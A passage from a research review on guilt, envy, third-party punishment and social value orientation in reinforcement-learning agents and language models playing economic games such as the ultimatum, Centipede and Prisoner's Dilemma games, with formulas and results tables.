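In the one-shot choices, $a$ was about 0.5 and $q$ was near zero, which gives a guilt weight of about 0.5 and an envy weight of about −0.5. Negative envy means a model would give up some of its own payoff to help a partner who was already ahead. This is an extreme version of the profile in the older studies. But in the dilemmas, $a$ also fell to almost zero, so both weights were near zero and the models mostly pursued their own payoffs.

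Abels and colleagues used the preferences from the one-shot choices to predict play in the last round of each dilemma, when there were no later rounds to plan for. In every dilemma, every model earned more for itself than they predicted. A high-guilt, low-envy profile may therefore better describe how a model answers a question about dividing money than how it plays a game.

### Punishing unfairness between others

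Many language models pay to punish unfairness more than people do, provided that someone else is the victim, which suggests that they object to it.

*Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with four models: GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. One player divides 30 points with another. An observer who starts with 10 points can then give up between 0 and 9 of them to reduce the divider's earnings to zero. The other player gains nothing. All four models punished more often than people did, and the odds of punishment were about 12 times as high for o3-mini and 45 times as high for DeepSeek-R1 as for people.

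People punished more as the split became more unequal and less as the cost of punishing rose. The models mostly did not punish a 15:15 split, but their punishment jumped at 16:14 and stayed high at more unequal splits. They also responded less to cost than people did, and GPT-3.5 punished more when punishing was more expensive.

Some of the difference came from the prompt. In the main experiment, participants reported their emotions before deciding whether to punish. Liu and colleagues compared this with a version without emotion reports and found that reporting increased punishment, by more in three of the four models than in people.

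In *Simulating Prosocial Behavior and Social Contagion in LLM Agents under Institutional Interventions*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the same punishment game in a simulation framework called ProSim. They gave each model 104 personas, with demographic details and personality traits, and compared the results with 54 people. DeepSeek-V3 punished most, largely regardless of the cost, while Qwen-2.5 rarely punished. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o punished about as often as people on average. GPT-3.5's result differs greatly from the one in *Outraged AI*, even though the two teams shared members. The personas, the prompts or the small human sample could explain the difference.

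Fehr and Schmidt's version of inequity aversion can't explain this behaviour. In a 20:10 split with free punishment, an observer that does nothing has 10 points, 10 fewer than the divider and the same as the victim. Its envy penalty, averaged over the two others, is $5\alpha$. If it punishes, the divider has 0 and the observer is 10 points ahead, so its guilt penalty is $5\beta$. Punishing is therefore worthwhile only if $\alpha > \beta$, and any cost makes it less attractive. With Gemma's fitted weights, an observer should never punish this split.

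The formula doesn't explain the jump at 16:14 either. After an equal split, the observer is 5 points behind each player, so its envy penalty is again $5\alpha$. The observer is equally far behind on average whether or not the other two divide the points fairly.

A model can therefore accept a bad offer and still punish unfairness between others, because envy is a different motive that concerns the model's own position, while punishment in this game seems to follow a rule that people should split things equally. Such a rule would explain both why punishment jumps at the smallest inequality and why its cost has little effect.

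Training could explain why language models accept low offers but give up points to punish selfish strangers. Cook and colleagues point out that training on human feedback may favour answers that people approve of, even when those answers lower the model's payoff. Accepting a small share can look modest, and punishing a selfish stranger can look principled. Indifference to points would explain only the punishment, because a model that didn't value points should reject low offers just as readily.

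There is little evidence that a single model both accepts low offers and punishes heavily. GPT-3.5 accepted low offers in *LLM economicus?* and punished heavily in *Outraged AI*, but the two studies used different prompts. Qwen2.5-7B showed the reverse pattern. Its threshold for accepting offers was 33 points out of 100 in Bin Tareaf's experiment, but it rarely punished in ProSim. A proper test would give the same models both games, with matched wording and without asking them to report emotions.

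### A prediction for public goods and commons

If some models really do have much guilt and little envy, and the original gridworld pattern holds for them, with guilt helping in Cleanup and envy in Harvest, they should provide public goods better than they protect commons. None of the researchers above makes this prediction, which is an inference from combining their measurements with the small-agent results. Both parts are uncertain, because the models' levels of guilt and envy change with the task, and envy made things worse in some later versions of Harvest.

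Third-party punishment complicates the prediction. In Harvest, envious agents protected the apples only by fining others, and a model that punishes any unequal split might protect a commons in the same way without envy. The prediction is therefore clearest for commons games without punishment. Where punishment is possible, a model that largely ignores how much reward punishing uses up could protect the resource and still waste much of the gain.

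A fair test would measure how close each model comes to the best possible group return in each game. The prediction would look weaker if high-guilt, low-envy models did as well in commons games as in public goods games when neither allows punishment, or if guilt measured in dictator games were unrelated to how much models contribute. Models might protect a commons simply by calculating how much they can safely take, in which case guilt and envy would matter much less for them than for small agents.

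The existing evidence gives the prediction little support. Among the models that completed the public goods game in Bin Tareaf's experiments, the two with the lowest ultimatum offers, about 22% each, ended the game contributing 99% and 100% of their points. Qwen3-32B offered 49% and ended by contributing nothing. Since offers are a poor measure of guilt, this is only weak evidence against a link. Abels and colleagues found that Muse Glimmer and Qwen 3.8 left their partners with little in the public goods game and more in the commons game, the opposite of what the prediction suggests. But neither model showed much guilt in those games, and taking too much from the commons also lowered a model's own return, so self-interest alone could explain their restraint in the commons game.

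## Social value orientation as a reward in gridworlds

Guilt and envy both push an agent towards earning the same as everyone else. Social value orientation (SVO), an idea from social psychology, lets the designer choose a different division as the goal, even one in which the agent keeps almost nothing. In *Social Diversity and Social Preferences in Mixed-Motive Reinforcement Learning*, McKee, Gemp and colleagues (2020) turned SVO into a reward for small RL agents and asked whether a group does better when its members share one orientation or have different ones.

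The social value orientation reward draws on interdependence theory, which Harold Kelley and John Thibaut set out in 1978. In this theory, people transform the payoffs in a game's rules (the "given matrix") according to their own preferences, then act on the transformed payoffs (the "effective matrix"). For example, in a Prisoner's Dilemma, two cooperators might get 3 points each, two defectors 1 each, and a lone defector 5 while its partner gets 0. A selfish player defects, because 5 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. For a player who cares only about the partner's points, cooperating with a cooperator is worth 3 and defecting 0, while cooperating with a defector is worth 5 and defecting 1. Cooperating is therefore this player's better move in both cases, even though the rules are the same.

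### The reward angle

McKee and colleagues summarise how a group divides its rewards with a single angle for each agent,

$$\theta(R) = \arctan\left(\frac{\bar r_{-i}}{r_i}\right),$$

where $r_i$ is the agent's own reward and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average reward of the others. At 0° the agent has everything, at 45° it earns as much as the others' average, and at 90° it has nothing. Each agent has a target angle, its SVO, and learns from

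$$U_i = r_i - w\,\left|\theta^{\text{SVO}} - \theta(R)\right|.$$

The weight $w$ sets how much the target matters. The rewards used to compute the angle are smoothed over time, as in Hughes and colleagues' inequity-averse agents.

Suppose an agent has earned a reward of 4, the others have earned 1 on average, its target angle is 45° and $w$ is 0.2. The observed angle is about 14°, so the gap is 31°, or 0.54 radians, and the penalty is about 0.11. If every reward in the game were ten times larger, the angle and the penalty would stay the same, while the agent's own reward would rise from 4 to 40. An inequity-aversion penalty would also grow tenfold. The SVO term therefore has less influence in games with larger rewards, and the designer has to tune $w$ for each game.

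Because the term depends only on a ratio, it can have odd effects. If the others' average rises from 4 to 8 while the agent stays at 4, the angle moves from 45° to 63°, and an agent with a 45° target loses reward because the others earned more. A group meets the 45° target equally well whether each agent earns one apple or a hundred. An agent with a 0° target loses reward whenever the others earn anything, so it is not indifferent to them.

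In the pot game, the target makes a large difference when nobody else contributes. Keeping the dollar leaves all five players with $1, an angle of 45°. Contributing it leaves the player with 60 cents and the others with $1.60 each, an angle of 69°. A player with a 45° target has no reason to contribute at any weight, because keeping the dollar pays more and matches the target exactly. For a player with a 90° target, contributing brings the angle 24° closer to the target, which makes up for the lost 40 cents if $w$ is above about 0.94. When the other four all contribute, either player needs a weight above 2.3 to contribute. The player with the 90° target therefore has the strongest incentive to contribute when nobody else does, a case in which guilt provides no incentive.

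### Uniform and mixed populations

McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents and drew five at random for each episode, so each agent played in different groups. The games were Cleanup and HarvestPatch, a version of Harvest in which apples grow in separate patches.

For each game they trained twelve uniform populations, four each with targets of 0°, 45° and 90°. They also trained 80 mixed populations, with targets drawn from normal distributions whose standard deviations ran from 5.6° to 11.3°. The table gives average collective returns and equality scores, where 1 means everyone earned the same and 0 means one agent earned everything.

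| Population | HarvestPatch return | Equality | Cleanup return | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform, 0° | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| Uniform, 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| Uniform, 90° | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, mean 15° | 553 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.34 |
| Mixed, mean 30° | 659 | 0.94 | 2 | 0.40 |
| Mixed, mean 45° | 764 | 0.95 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Mixed, mean 60° | 861 | 0.91 | 319 | 0.64 |
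| Mixed, mean 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

A target of 45° did little in HarvestPatch and almost nothing in Cleanup. In HarvestPatch, the equality scores show that agents with a target of 0° already divided the apples almost equally, so a preference for equal division may have had little to correct. Cleanup starts out like the pot game with no contributors, where a 45° target gives an agent no reason to contribute first. The weight may also have played a part, since McKee and colleagues chose it (0.2 in HarvestPatch, 0.1 in Cleanup) by testing only altruistic populations, and another value might have suited a 45° target better.

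Populations made up entirely of altruists earned far more in both games, but a few agents collected most of the reward. Each agent's target was to earn nothing while the others earned something, but the group could earn reward only if some agents ate apples. Most agents learned to support the group, and a small number specialised in eating, against their own target.

McKee and colleagues call this a variant of the lazy agent problem. *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning* (Sunehag, Lever and colleagues, 2017) used that name for a failure seen when a single learner controlled a whole team through one shared reward. Once one agent learns something useful, the second agent's early attempts get in the way and lower the team's reward, so the second agent learns to do nothing. The paper gives the example of a two-player football team in which the weaker scorer stops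 taking shots. The altruists in Cleanup still do the cleaning, but they have stopped learning to earn any reward for themselves.

Fixed roles are a liability when groups form at random. For example, if six of the 30 agents had specialised in eating, about 30% of random groups of five would contain none of them.

### Did diversity help?

The best mixed populations earned a higher collective return than the uniform altruists in Cleanup (1,939 versus 564) but a lower one in HarvestPatch (1,168 versus 1,553). Since a high total can be divided very unequally, McKee and colleagues also compared median returns. The mixed populations had the higher median in both games, about 1.8 times the altruists' in HarvestPatch and 3.4 times in Cleanup.

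These comparisons don't isolate the effect of diversity. No uniform population had a target of 75°, so the Cleanup result could come from the mix of targets or from a target that lets agents earn some reward themselves. At 75° an agent is on target when the others earn 3.7 times as much as it does, whereas at 90° it is on target only if it earns nothing. The comparison of medians also confounds diversity with the choice of targets, because it pools all the uniform populations, two thirds of which had targets of 0° or 45°.

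Mixed and uniform populations share only one average target, 45°, where the mixed groups did only slightly better (764 against 666 in HarvestPatch, 6 against 1 in Cleanup). Among mixed populations with a high average target, those with a wider spread of targets had a somewhat higher median return in HarvestPatch. McKee and colleagues found no significant effect of this kind in Cleanup, the game where mixing seemed to help most. Training uniform populations at 75° would be a simple way to settle the question.

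There is better evidence that an agent's own target shapes its behaviour. McKee and colleagues took one successful mixed population from each game, both with an average target of 75°, and watched 100 episodes. In HarvestPatch, agents with higher targets were more likely to leave the last apple in a patch and kept further away from other agents, which spread the harvesting over more patches. In Cleanup, agents with higher targets removed more waste and set off for the river while they could still see apples, whereas Willis and colleagues' self-interested cleaners came back only after the apples had stopped growing. In both of McKee and colleagues' populations, the division of rewards was still somewhat more selfish than the agents' targets.

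### The same formula in more games

Guo and colleagues included McKee and colleagues' formula in *SocialJax* and trained uniform groups at five angles. The last column of the table shows agents trained on their own rewards with no SVO term.

| Game | 0° | 22.5° | 45° | 67.5° | 90° | No SVO term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Up | 0 | 0 | 51 | 1,060 | 1,411 | 0 |
| Harvest: Open | 80 | 69 | 68 | 238 | 255 | 67 |
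| Gift Refinement | 104 | 105 | 105 | 107 | 228 | 105 |
| Coop Mining | 210 | 208 | 416 | 630 | 648 | 446 |
| Mushrooms | 6 | 51 | 292 | 321 | 401 | 232 |
| Coins | 12 | 60 | 160 | 162 | 162 | 39 |

Clean Up and Harvest repeat the earlier pattern, with little or no gain up to 45° and a large one above it. In Coins, 45° works as well as 90°. The difference may come from how soon an action affects the other players. In Coins, two players collect coins, and taking a coin of the other's colour earns 1 point and takes 2 points from the other player. The harm is immediate, so the angle changes as soon as the agent takes the coin. In Clean Up and Harvest the effect on others arrives much later, and in Gift Refinement, where tokens triple when a player gives them away, nobody earns anything until someone cashes them in. Delay also removed the benefit of guilt and envy in Hughes and colleagues' experiments.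 This explanation is only a guess, partly because Guo and colleagues tuned the weight at 90° and then kept it for the other angles.

The 0° column shows that "individualistic" SVO agents can do much worse than ordinary selfish ones. In Mushrooms, where some mushrooms feed only the eater and others feed the other players, they earned 6, while agents with no SVO term earned 232. In Coop Mining the figures were 210 and 446. A difference in this direction is expected, because the formula penalises an agent with a 0° target when other players succeed. Comparing 90° with 0° therefore exaggerates how much altruism improves on ordinary selfish learning.

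Altruism also lowered earnings in Harvest. In the open map, agents with a 90° target left about 38 apples standing but earned only 255, while agents trained on a common reward left 24 and earned 420. Guo and colleagues suggest that altruistic agents leave apples for others that nobody then picks. An agent can raise its angle by not eating, much as strongly guilty agents in Cleanup escaped their penalty.

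In Clean Up, Guo and colleagues' uniform groups did better at a target of 90° than at 67.5°. If pure altruism had held back McKee and colleagues' uniform populations, the lower target should have helped here. But the two experiments used different learning algorithms, group sizes and weights, and only McKee and colleagues' agents had to cope with changing groups drawn from a larger population.

### A weighted sum instead of a target

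Later researchers often replace the target with a sum. Madhushani, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneous Social Value Orientation Leads to Meaningful Diversity in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, gave each agent the reward

$$r_i\cos\theta + \bar r_{-i}\sin\theta.$$

At 0°, this is only the agent's own reward. At higher angles, the agent always gains when others earn more, so an outcome where everyone earns equally little is no longer as good as one where everyone earns equally much.

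An agent at 45° cares less about each of the other players than it seems to, because the formula averages their rewards. In a group of five, an apple for one other player raises that average by a quarter of an apple, so the agent values it a quarter as much as an apple of its own. To value everyone's apples equally, it needs an angle whose tangent is 4, about 76°. In a group of seven, it needs about 81°. The 76° figure is close to the 75° average that did best in McKee and colleagues' Cleanup, but their agents aimed for a ratio, so the match may be a coincidence.

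Mohamed and colleagues added a weighted sum of this kind, computed from smoothed rewards, to each agent's own reward. In Cleanup, groups of five collected 1,405 apples, compared with 248 for selfish agents. In Harvest, groups of seven reached 744, the highest of any method in that experiment, compared with 211 for selfish agents. A control that scaled up each agent's own reward and ignored the others' rewards reached 302, so some of the gain in Harvest came from making the reward larger.

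Rewards were again very unequal. In Cleanup the poorest agent earned about 5 apples, and the two lowest earners did 86% of the cleaning. In Harvest the poorest agent earned 3, compared with 28 for the poorest selfish agent. Since rewards are also concentrated under the weighted sum, the target formula can't be the only cause. When the weights are equal, the sum is the same whichever agent eats an apple, so it doesn't discourage a permanent split between cleaners and eaters.

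Wei and colleagues tried to correct this by combining altruism with fairness. For two players, their utility is

$$\left(\alpha\, r_{\text{self}}^{\rho} + (1-\alpha)\, r_{\text{other}}^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho},$$

where $\alpha$ here measures selfishness. With $\rho = 1$ it is an ordinary weighted average, and as $\rho$ falls it moves towards the smaller of the two rewards. Suppose the two players earn 4 and 1 and $\alpha$ is one half. The utility is 2.5 at $\rho=1$ but only 1.6 at $\rho=-1$, while an even split of the same total is worth 2.5 in both cases. Wei and colleagues applied the formula to future returns rather than past rewards, and their agents earned more, and shared it more equally, than selfish or inequity-averse ones. Varying the two parts separately suggested that altruism led agents to contribute and fairness led them to share the work.

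Both kinds of SVO also require agents to know what the others earn, which Mohamed and colleagues consider unrealistic outside a simulation. So they tried SVO with estimated rewards, as they had for guilt, but used the estimates to adjust how strongly each agent reinforces its actions. In Cleanup, these groups gave up some output, collecting 1,205 apples, but the poorest agent did much better, with 84. In Harvest, they earned 213, no more than selfish agents.

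Comparing rewards also becomes misleading when agents value things differently. Demir and colleagues found that SVO, like inequity aversion, worked poorly in such cases and sometimes gave agents an incentive to defect. For example, if one agent gets 0.5 points per apple and another gets 1.5, the first must eat three times as many apples for their rewards to be equal. Multiplying only one agent's rewards changes the SVO angle, although multiplying everyone's by the same number does not. The changes that had helped their inequity-averse agents also made SVO agents of every type cooperate more.

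### Meeting unfamiliar partners

McKee and colleagues argued that mixed populations produce more general policies, but their agents only played with members of their own population. Madhushani and colleagues tested generalisation more directly. They first trained four agents with angles of −15°, 0°, 60° and 75° in two-player versions of Stag Hunt, Chicken and the Prisoner's Dilemma. An agent with a negative angle gains when others lose. Players walk around collecting "cooperate" and "defect" tokens, and the mix each holds when they meet determines the payoffs. Agents with higher angles collected a larger share of cooperative tokens, while four agents trained without SVO behaved much alike. The same held in a five-player mushroom game.

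They then froze these agents and trained a new, selfish agent to do as well as possible against them. Finally, they tested the newcomer with partners it had never met, including some that cooperate only as long as the other player does. Scores run from 0 for the worst agent in a test to 1 for the best, averaged over tests:

| Game | Trained with SVO partners | Trained with selfish partners |
|---|---|---|
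| Stag Hunt | 0.876 | 0.856 |
| Chicken | 0.696 | 0.745 |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0.738 | 0.777 |
| Mushrooms | 0.619 | 0.612 |

In the Stag Hunt, the selfish partners always defected, so an agent trained with them learned to defect too. An agent trained with the SVO partners met both cooperators and defectors and learned to match whichever it faced. Partner diversity is intended to produce this adaptation, but the gain was only 0.02. In Chicken, agents trained with SVO partners also learned to adapt to the other player, but scored lower than agents trained with selfish partners.

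In the Prisoner's Dilemma the method failed because the SVO partners didn't respond to what the other player did. With the payoffs given earlier, which Madhushani and colleagues also used, the weighted sum favors cooperating at angles above about 34° and defecting at angles below about 14°, whatever the partner does. Two of the four training partners were above that range and always had reason to cooperate, and the other two were below it and always had reason to defect. The newcomer's best reply was therefore to defect against all four, which does badly against partners who retaliate.

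## Social value orientation written into a language model's prompt

Researchers can give a language model a social value orientation (SVO) by describing it in the prompt. *Heterogeneous Value Alignment Evaluation for Large Language Models* (2023) did this with four orientations, from competitive to altruistic, and used an SVO questionnaire to check whether the models' answers matched. Acting on an orientation in a game is harder, because the model has to work out what the orientation implies for each move. *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* compares models' play with records of how people with known orientations played.

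### Two Centipede Games

Players A and B take turns over six steps. The pot starts at 40 points and grows by 40 each time someone passes. A player who stops the game takes 75% of the pot, and the other player gets 25%. If B passes at the sixth step, both players get nothing in the "zero-end" game and split 280 points equally in the "fair-end" game.

| Game stops at step | 1 (A) | 2 (B) | 3 (A) | 4 (B) | 5 (A) | 6 (B) | Never |
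|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gets | 30 | 20 | 90 | 40 | 150 | 60 | 0 or 140 |
| B gets | 10 | 60 | 30 | 120 | 50 | 180 | 0 or 140 |

A selfish B stops at step 6, because 180 points is more than either 140 or 0. A selfish A who expects this stops at step 5, because 150 is more than 60. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, so A stops at step 1 with 30 points.

Concern for the other player changes when a player should pass. Suppose B values each of A's points at $w$ of its own. At step 6 of the fair-end game, stopping is worth $180+60w$ to B and passing is worth $140+140w$, so B should pass if $w$ is above 0.5, which corresponds to a social value orientation angle of about 27°. In the zero-end game, passing at step 6 leaves both players with nothing, so even an altruist should stop. More prosocial players should therefore pass more readily at every step except step 6 of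 the zero-end game.

Saponara, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) ran the zero-end game with 164 people and the fair-end game with 162 in *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour*. Zero-end games most often stopped at step 2 or 3, and the chance that a game still in progress would stop rose by about 12 percentage points per step. In the fair-end game, that chance stayed near 20%, and games tended to end either very early or with the equal split. People who departed from the selfish strategy tended to have a higher SVO, but some of those who did so in the fair-end game were individualists. The prospect of an equal split therefore seems to have influenced people with little general concern for others.

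### Giving a model a person's orientation

The human participants had also answered the SVO Slider Measure, six questions that each offer nine ways to divide points with another person. The first runs from 100 for oneself and 50 for the other to the reverse. The score is the angle

$$\arctan\left(\frac{\bar c_{\text{other}}-50}{\bar c_{\text{self}}-50}\right),$$

where the two $\bar c$ terms are the average points given to the other person and kept. Someone who always takes the most available, and is generous only when it costs nothing, keeps 92.5 on average and gives 55.8, a score of 8°. Scores from about 22° to 57° count as prosocial.

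The researchers took 56 patterns of answers from the human sample and wrote a prompt for each. Each prompt listed the six choices, gave the angle and its category, and told the model that it "must act accordingly during other tasks". In a second version, the model had to predict what a participant with that profile would do.

The researchers tested eight models with reasoning switched off: GPT-5.1, GPT-5.4 and its Mini and Nano versions, Qwen3.5 9B and 27B, Llama 3.3 70B, and Gemma 4 31B. The models had no actual opponent. At each step, the researchers told the model that both players had passed so far and asked it to answer X (stop) or Y (pass). They then read the probability that the model assigned to each letter as the first token of its reply, and rescaled the two probabilities to sum to 1. For example, 0.6 for X and 0.2 for Y gives a 75% chance of stopping. They averaged the results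 over the 56 profiles, giving common profiles more weight.

That average may overstate how often the models stop at late steps. Suppose half of all players always stop and half always pass. In real games only the passers reach step 3, so nobody stops there, but an average over every profile gives a stopping rate of 50%.

### What the profiles changed

Without a profile, most models were far more predictable than people and played both games similarly. GPT-5.4 Nano, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma 4 stopped at nearly every opportunity. GPT-5.1 always passed in the fair-end game, whereas GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, always stopped from step 3 on.

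The models behaved more like people when given profiles. The error below is the average difference between a model's probability of stopping and people's, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | Zero-end | Fair-end |
|---|---|---|
| Error without a profile | 0.32 | 0.46 |
| Error with profiles | 0.24 | 0.28 |
| Average reduction per model | 25% | 36% |

Many of the remaining errors are large. In the zero-end game, a player that stops at random half the time matches people better than every model except Qwen3.5-27B and GPT-5.4 Mini. The random player probably does well there because human stopping rates climb gradually through the middle of the range, while a model that almost always stops has large errors at the early steps. In the fair-end game, five of the eight models beat the random player. GPT-5.4 Mini had the best result, with an error of about 0.1, although it usually failed a six-question test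 of the rules.

The direction of the effect was more consistent than its accuracy. The researchers fitted a curve for each step to all eight models together, and those curves imply these chances of stopping:

| Step | Zero-end, 0° | Zero-end, 45° | Fair-end, 0° | Fair-end, 45° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33% | 12% | 31% | 10% |
| 2 | 61% | 32% | 60% | 18% |
| 3 | 79% | 43% | 78% | 26% |
| 4 | 66% | 56% | 58% | 35% |
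| 5 | 87% | 73% | 81% | 35% |
| 6 | 90% | 93% | 59% | 28% |

A higher SVO lowers the chance of stopping at every step except step 6 of the zero-end game, which is the only step where it shouldn't, so the models didn't just treat "prosocial" as an instruction to pass. But they respond less to the angle than a player who simply added up weighted points. At step 6 of the fair-end game, that player would always stop at 0° and always pass at 45°, while the models' stopping rate falls only from 59% to 28%. This could mean that each model responds weakly, or that some respond strongly and others hardly at all.

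The prompts were meant to make the model imitate people, including selfish ones, which can conflict with cooperation. GPT-5.1 had to stop more often than it did by default to match people in the fair-end game. A designer who wanted the equal split would do better to keep the model's default behavior.

### Why the researchers doubt that models have an SVO of their own

The researchers also gave the questionnaire to the models without any profile. On average, the models scored as more prosocial when predicting a participant's choices than when choosing for themselves. GPT-5.4 scored as self-interested when choosing for itself but as prosocial when predicting. Listing the options in reverse order lowered the average score, though GPT-5.4's rose. A model's score showed no relation to how it played the Centipede Games by default.

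The models' social value orientation (SVO) scores did not appear to measure a stable preference, because they changed when a list was reordered and did not predict how the models played. A profile supplied in the prompt still shifted the models' choices much as SVO does in people. The researchers conclude that the method works because models can translate a described preference into suitable moves, whether or not they hold one themselves.

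I find this convincing as far as the questionnaire goes. Default play stayed fairly steady when the researchers changed the wording or swapped the labels, so the models have stable habits in the game that the questionnaire doesn't pick up. Each prompt also supplied the choices, the angle and the category together, so a model may have relied mostly on the word "prosocial".

### SVO personas in a shared-risk game

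Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen (2025), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments*, had five personas play a whole game together, rather than make single decisions as in the Centipede prompts. In the game, Port of Mars, players run a settlement whose health starts at 100 and drops by 25 every round. If it reaches zero, everyone loses. Each round, each player divides ten time blocks between health, which rises by one point per block, and resources that earn points for that player alone. Keeping health steady takes five blocks from each player, not counting accidents. Players can also use "dirty cards", which earn points but harm the settlement.

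Gemini 1.5 Flash played all five roles for nine rounds. Its prompts explained social value orientation and gave the players angles of −15°, 0°, 15°, 30° and 60°.

| | −15° player | 60° player |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks spent on health per round | 3 | 7 |
| Dirty cards used when available | 60% | 20% |
| Average points | 10 | 4 |

The settlement survived in 81% of games, and in 71% when the players could not hold a meeting each round. Settlements tended to fail when the high-SVO players invested less. The players who supported the group earned the least from it, just as the altruists did in the gridworlds.

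The prompts made it much easier for the model to stay in character. When it decided how much to spend on health, the prompt included a reminder to consider its personality, and a single call to the model generated each meeting with all five personalities in the prompt. It is also unclear whether the SVO prompts caused the 81% survival rate. Slumbers and colleagues point out that this is well above the rate in recent human games, and suggest that the model may have a prosocial tendency that a selfish persona can't fully override.

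Personas can also exaggerate differences between people. In another test, each language model player was given one of four cultural worldviews instead of an angle, and average spending on health ranged from 13 blocks for one worldview to 34 for another. Among people with the same four worldviews, spending did not differ significantly.

### Altruistic prompts and taxed payoffs

*LLM-augmented Empirical Game Theoretic Simulation for Social-Ecological Systems* (Shi, Frantz and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing a prompt with a motive written as a number. It simulates nine farming households along the Amu Darya river in Central Asia for 100 years. Each year, every household decides how many fields to irrigate. Upstream farmers draw water first, and the rest flows to the farmers downstream and to a lake that has fish in it.

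In one version, language models chose the number of fields under an altruistic, balanced or purely self-interested prompt. In another, the researchers wrote the payoffs as equations and added a tax. A farmer who plans $s$ fields beside a neighbour who plans $s'$ pays

$$\tau\,(s+s')\,s.$$

With $\tau=0.25$ and four fields each, both pay a tax of 8. If one plans a fifth field, its own tax rises to 11.25. The table shows the budget of the poorest household after 100 years.

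| Who chooses the fields | Self-interested | Prosocial |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | −7,133 | −1,204 |
| gpt-oss-20b | −5,250 | −2,250 |
| QwQ-32B | −1,215 | −970 |
| Equations | −246 (no tax) | 4,042 (tax of 0.25) |

The altruistic prompt helped the poorest household with all three models, but the household still ended in debt each time. When Shi and colleagues also gave the models an explicit description of the game, the altruistic prompt helped with two models and made things worse with gpt-oss-20b, and the household again ended in debt every time. Only the taxed payoffs kept both farming and fishing going. The researchers conclude that prompts shape behaviour less effectively than payoffs.

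The comparison is indirect because no language model played the game with the tax. Instead, a standard game solver calculated the choices from which neither neighbour would gain by deviating. Even without a tax, the solver left the poorest household better off than any language model did under any prompt, so part of its advantage has nothing to do with prosocial motives. Some of the models' losses came from planning errors, which an altruistic prompt doesn't correct. When they had the game description, the models kept paying to irrigate as their budgets shrank and never chose to plant nothing. The experiment shows that asking for altruism wasn't enough to sustain the river, but finding out whether a tax works better on language models would require testing them with the taxed payoffs.

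### How stable a prompted disposition is

All these results depend on particular wordings, and small changes can have large effects. Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, kept the content of a persona the same but presented it in a plain, descriptive or tabular format. Two copies of GPT-5.2 playing ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma cooperated 98.2% of the time with the plain format and 23.0% with the descriptive one. Across four models, each model's largest difference between formats ranged from 7.7 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 77.7 for Claude Haiku 4.5.

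Much of that gap came from interaction between copies of the model. The same change of format moved GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points when it played its own copy, but by 27 points on average when it played fixed strategies. Each copy reacts to the other's moves, so a small initial difference can grow over the rounds. Claude and Gemini were also more sensitive to the format when they played copies, but DeepSeek was slightly less sensitive.

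A persona can even have the opposite of its intended effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) told models either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish" before ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma. They also multiplied every payoff by a constant ranging from 0.01 to 1,000, which leaves the incentives unchanged. The table shows the cooperation rate under the cooperative persona minus the rate under the selfish one, in percentage points.

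| Model | No payoff above 1 | Some payoffs above 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −22 | +21 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | −46 | +22 |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | −14 | +2 |
| Grok 4.20 | −44 | −30 |
| Qwen3 235B | −91 | −68 |

With small payoffs, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish. The researchers suggest several possible causes, including how models represent small numbers and differences in later training, but their design can't separate them. The scenario may also have contributed, because it describes a criminal interrogation, where "cooperative" could suggest helping the interrogators. That might explain the results for Qwen3 and Grok, but not why the effect reverses in Claude and Gemini as payoffs grow.

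A persona sometimes changes what a model writes but not what it does. *When artificial minds negotiate* (Ferraz, Olah and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models in an ultimatum game over €40, using prompts that set five levels of selfishness. When the models were proposers, equal offers fell from 91% at the lowest level to 17% at the highest. When they responded to an offer of €8, they accepted 69% of the time at the lowest level, 92% in the middle and 75% at the highest. Yet their written justifications became steadily more self-interested in both roles. *The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) found a similar mismatch outside economic games. Telling models to be agreeable greatly raised the agreeableness they reported on a questionnaire but barely changed how readily they gave in to a user's opinion.

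A cooperative instruction may also fail as a game goes on. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) reports that cooperation collapsed in the final rounds of a repeated three-player game, and that under cooperative instructions some agents kept contributing while others defected.

There is some evidence that models behave consistently, mostly when the behaviour is unprompted. In *The Emergence of Altruism in Large-Language-Model Agents Society* (2025), models split into egoistic and altruistic types, and the split persisted under every variation of the prompt. Together with the steady default play in the Centipede Games, this suggests that a model's existing tendencies may be harder to change than a disposition added in a sentence or two.

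### A penalty compared with a description

McKee and colleagues' agents lost reward throughout training for missing their target angle, but a language model given "60°" in its prompt faces no such penalty for acting selfishly. Slumbers and colleagues used roles and identities to motivate their players because, they say, language models have no natural analogue of reward.

The one clear advantage of describing the orientation in the prompt is that the model doesn't have to discover what helps others. Small agents with a 45° target earned almost nothing in Cleanup even after training, whereas the prosocial language model players in Port of Mars invested in health without any training in the game, because they could read in the rules what health was for.

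The effects of both the SVO penalty and the prompt depend on the scale of the payoffs. The penalty loses influence as a game's rewards grow, but a designer can predict this and raise its weight to match. A prompt has no such weight to adjust, and a designer could not have predicted from the sentence "You are cooperative" that it makes Claude and Gemini less cooperative when the payoffs are small.

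## Empathy-style training in small agents and in language models

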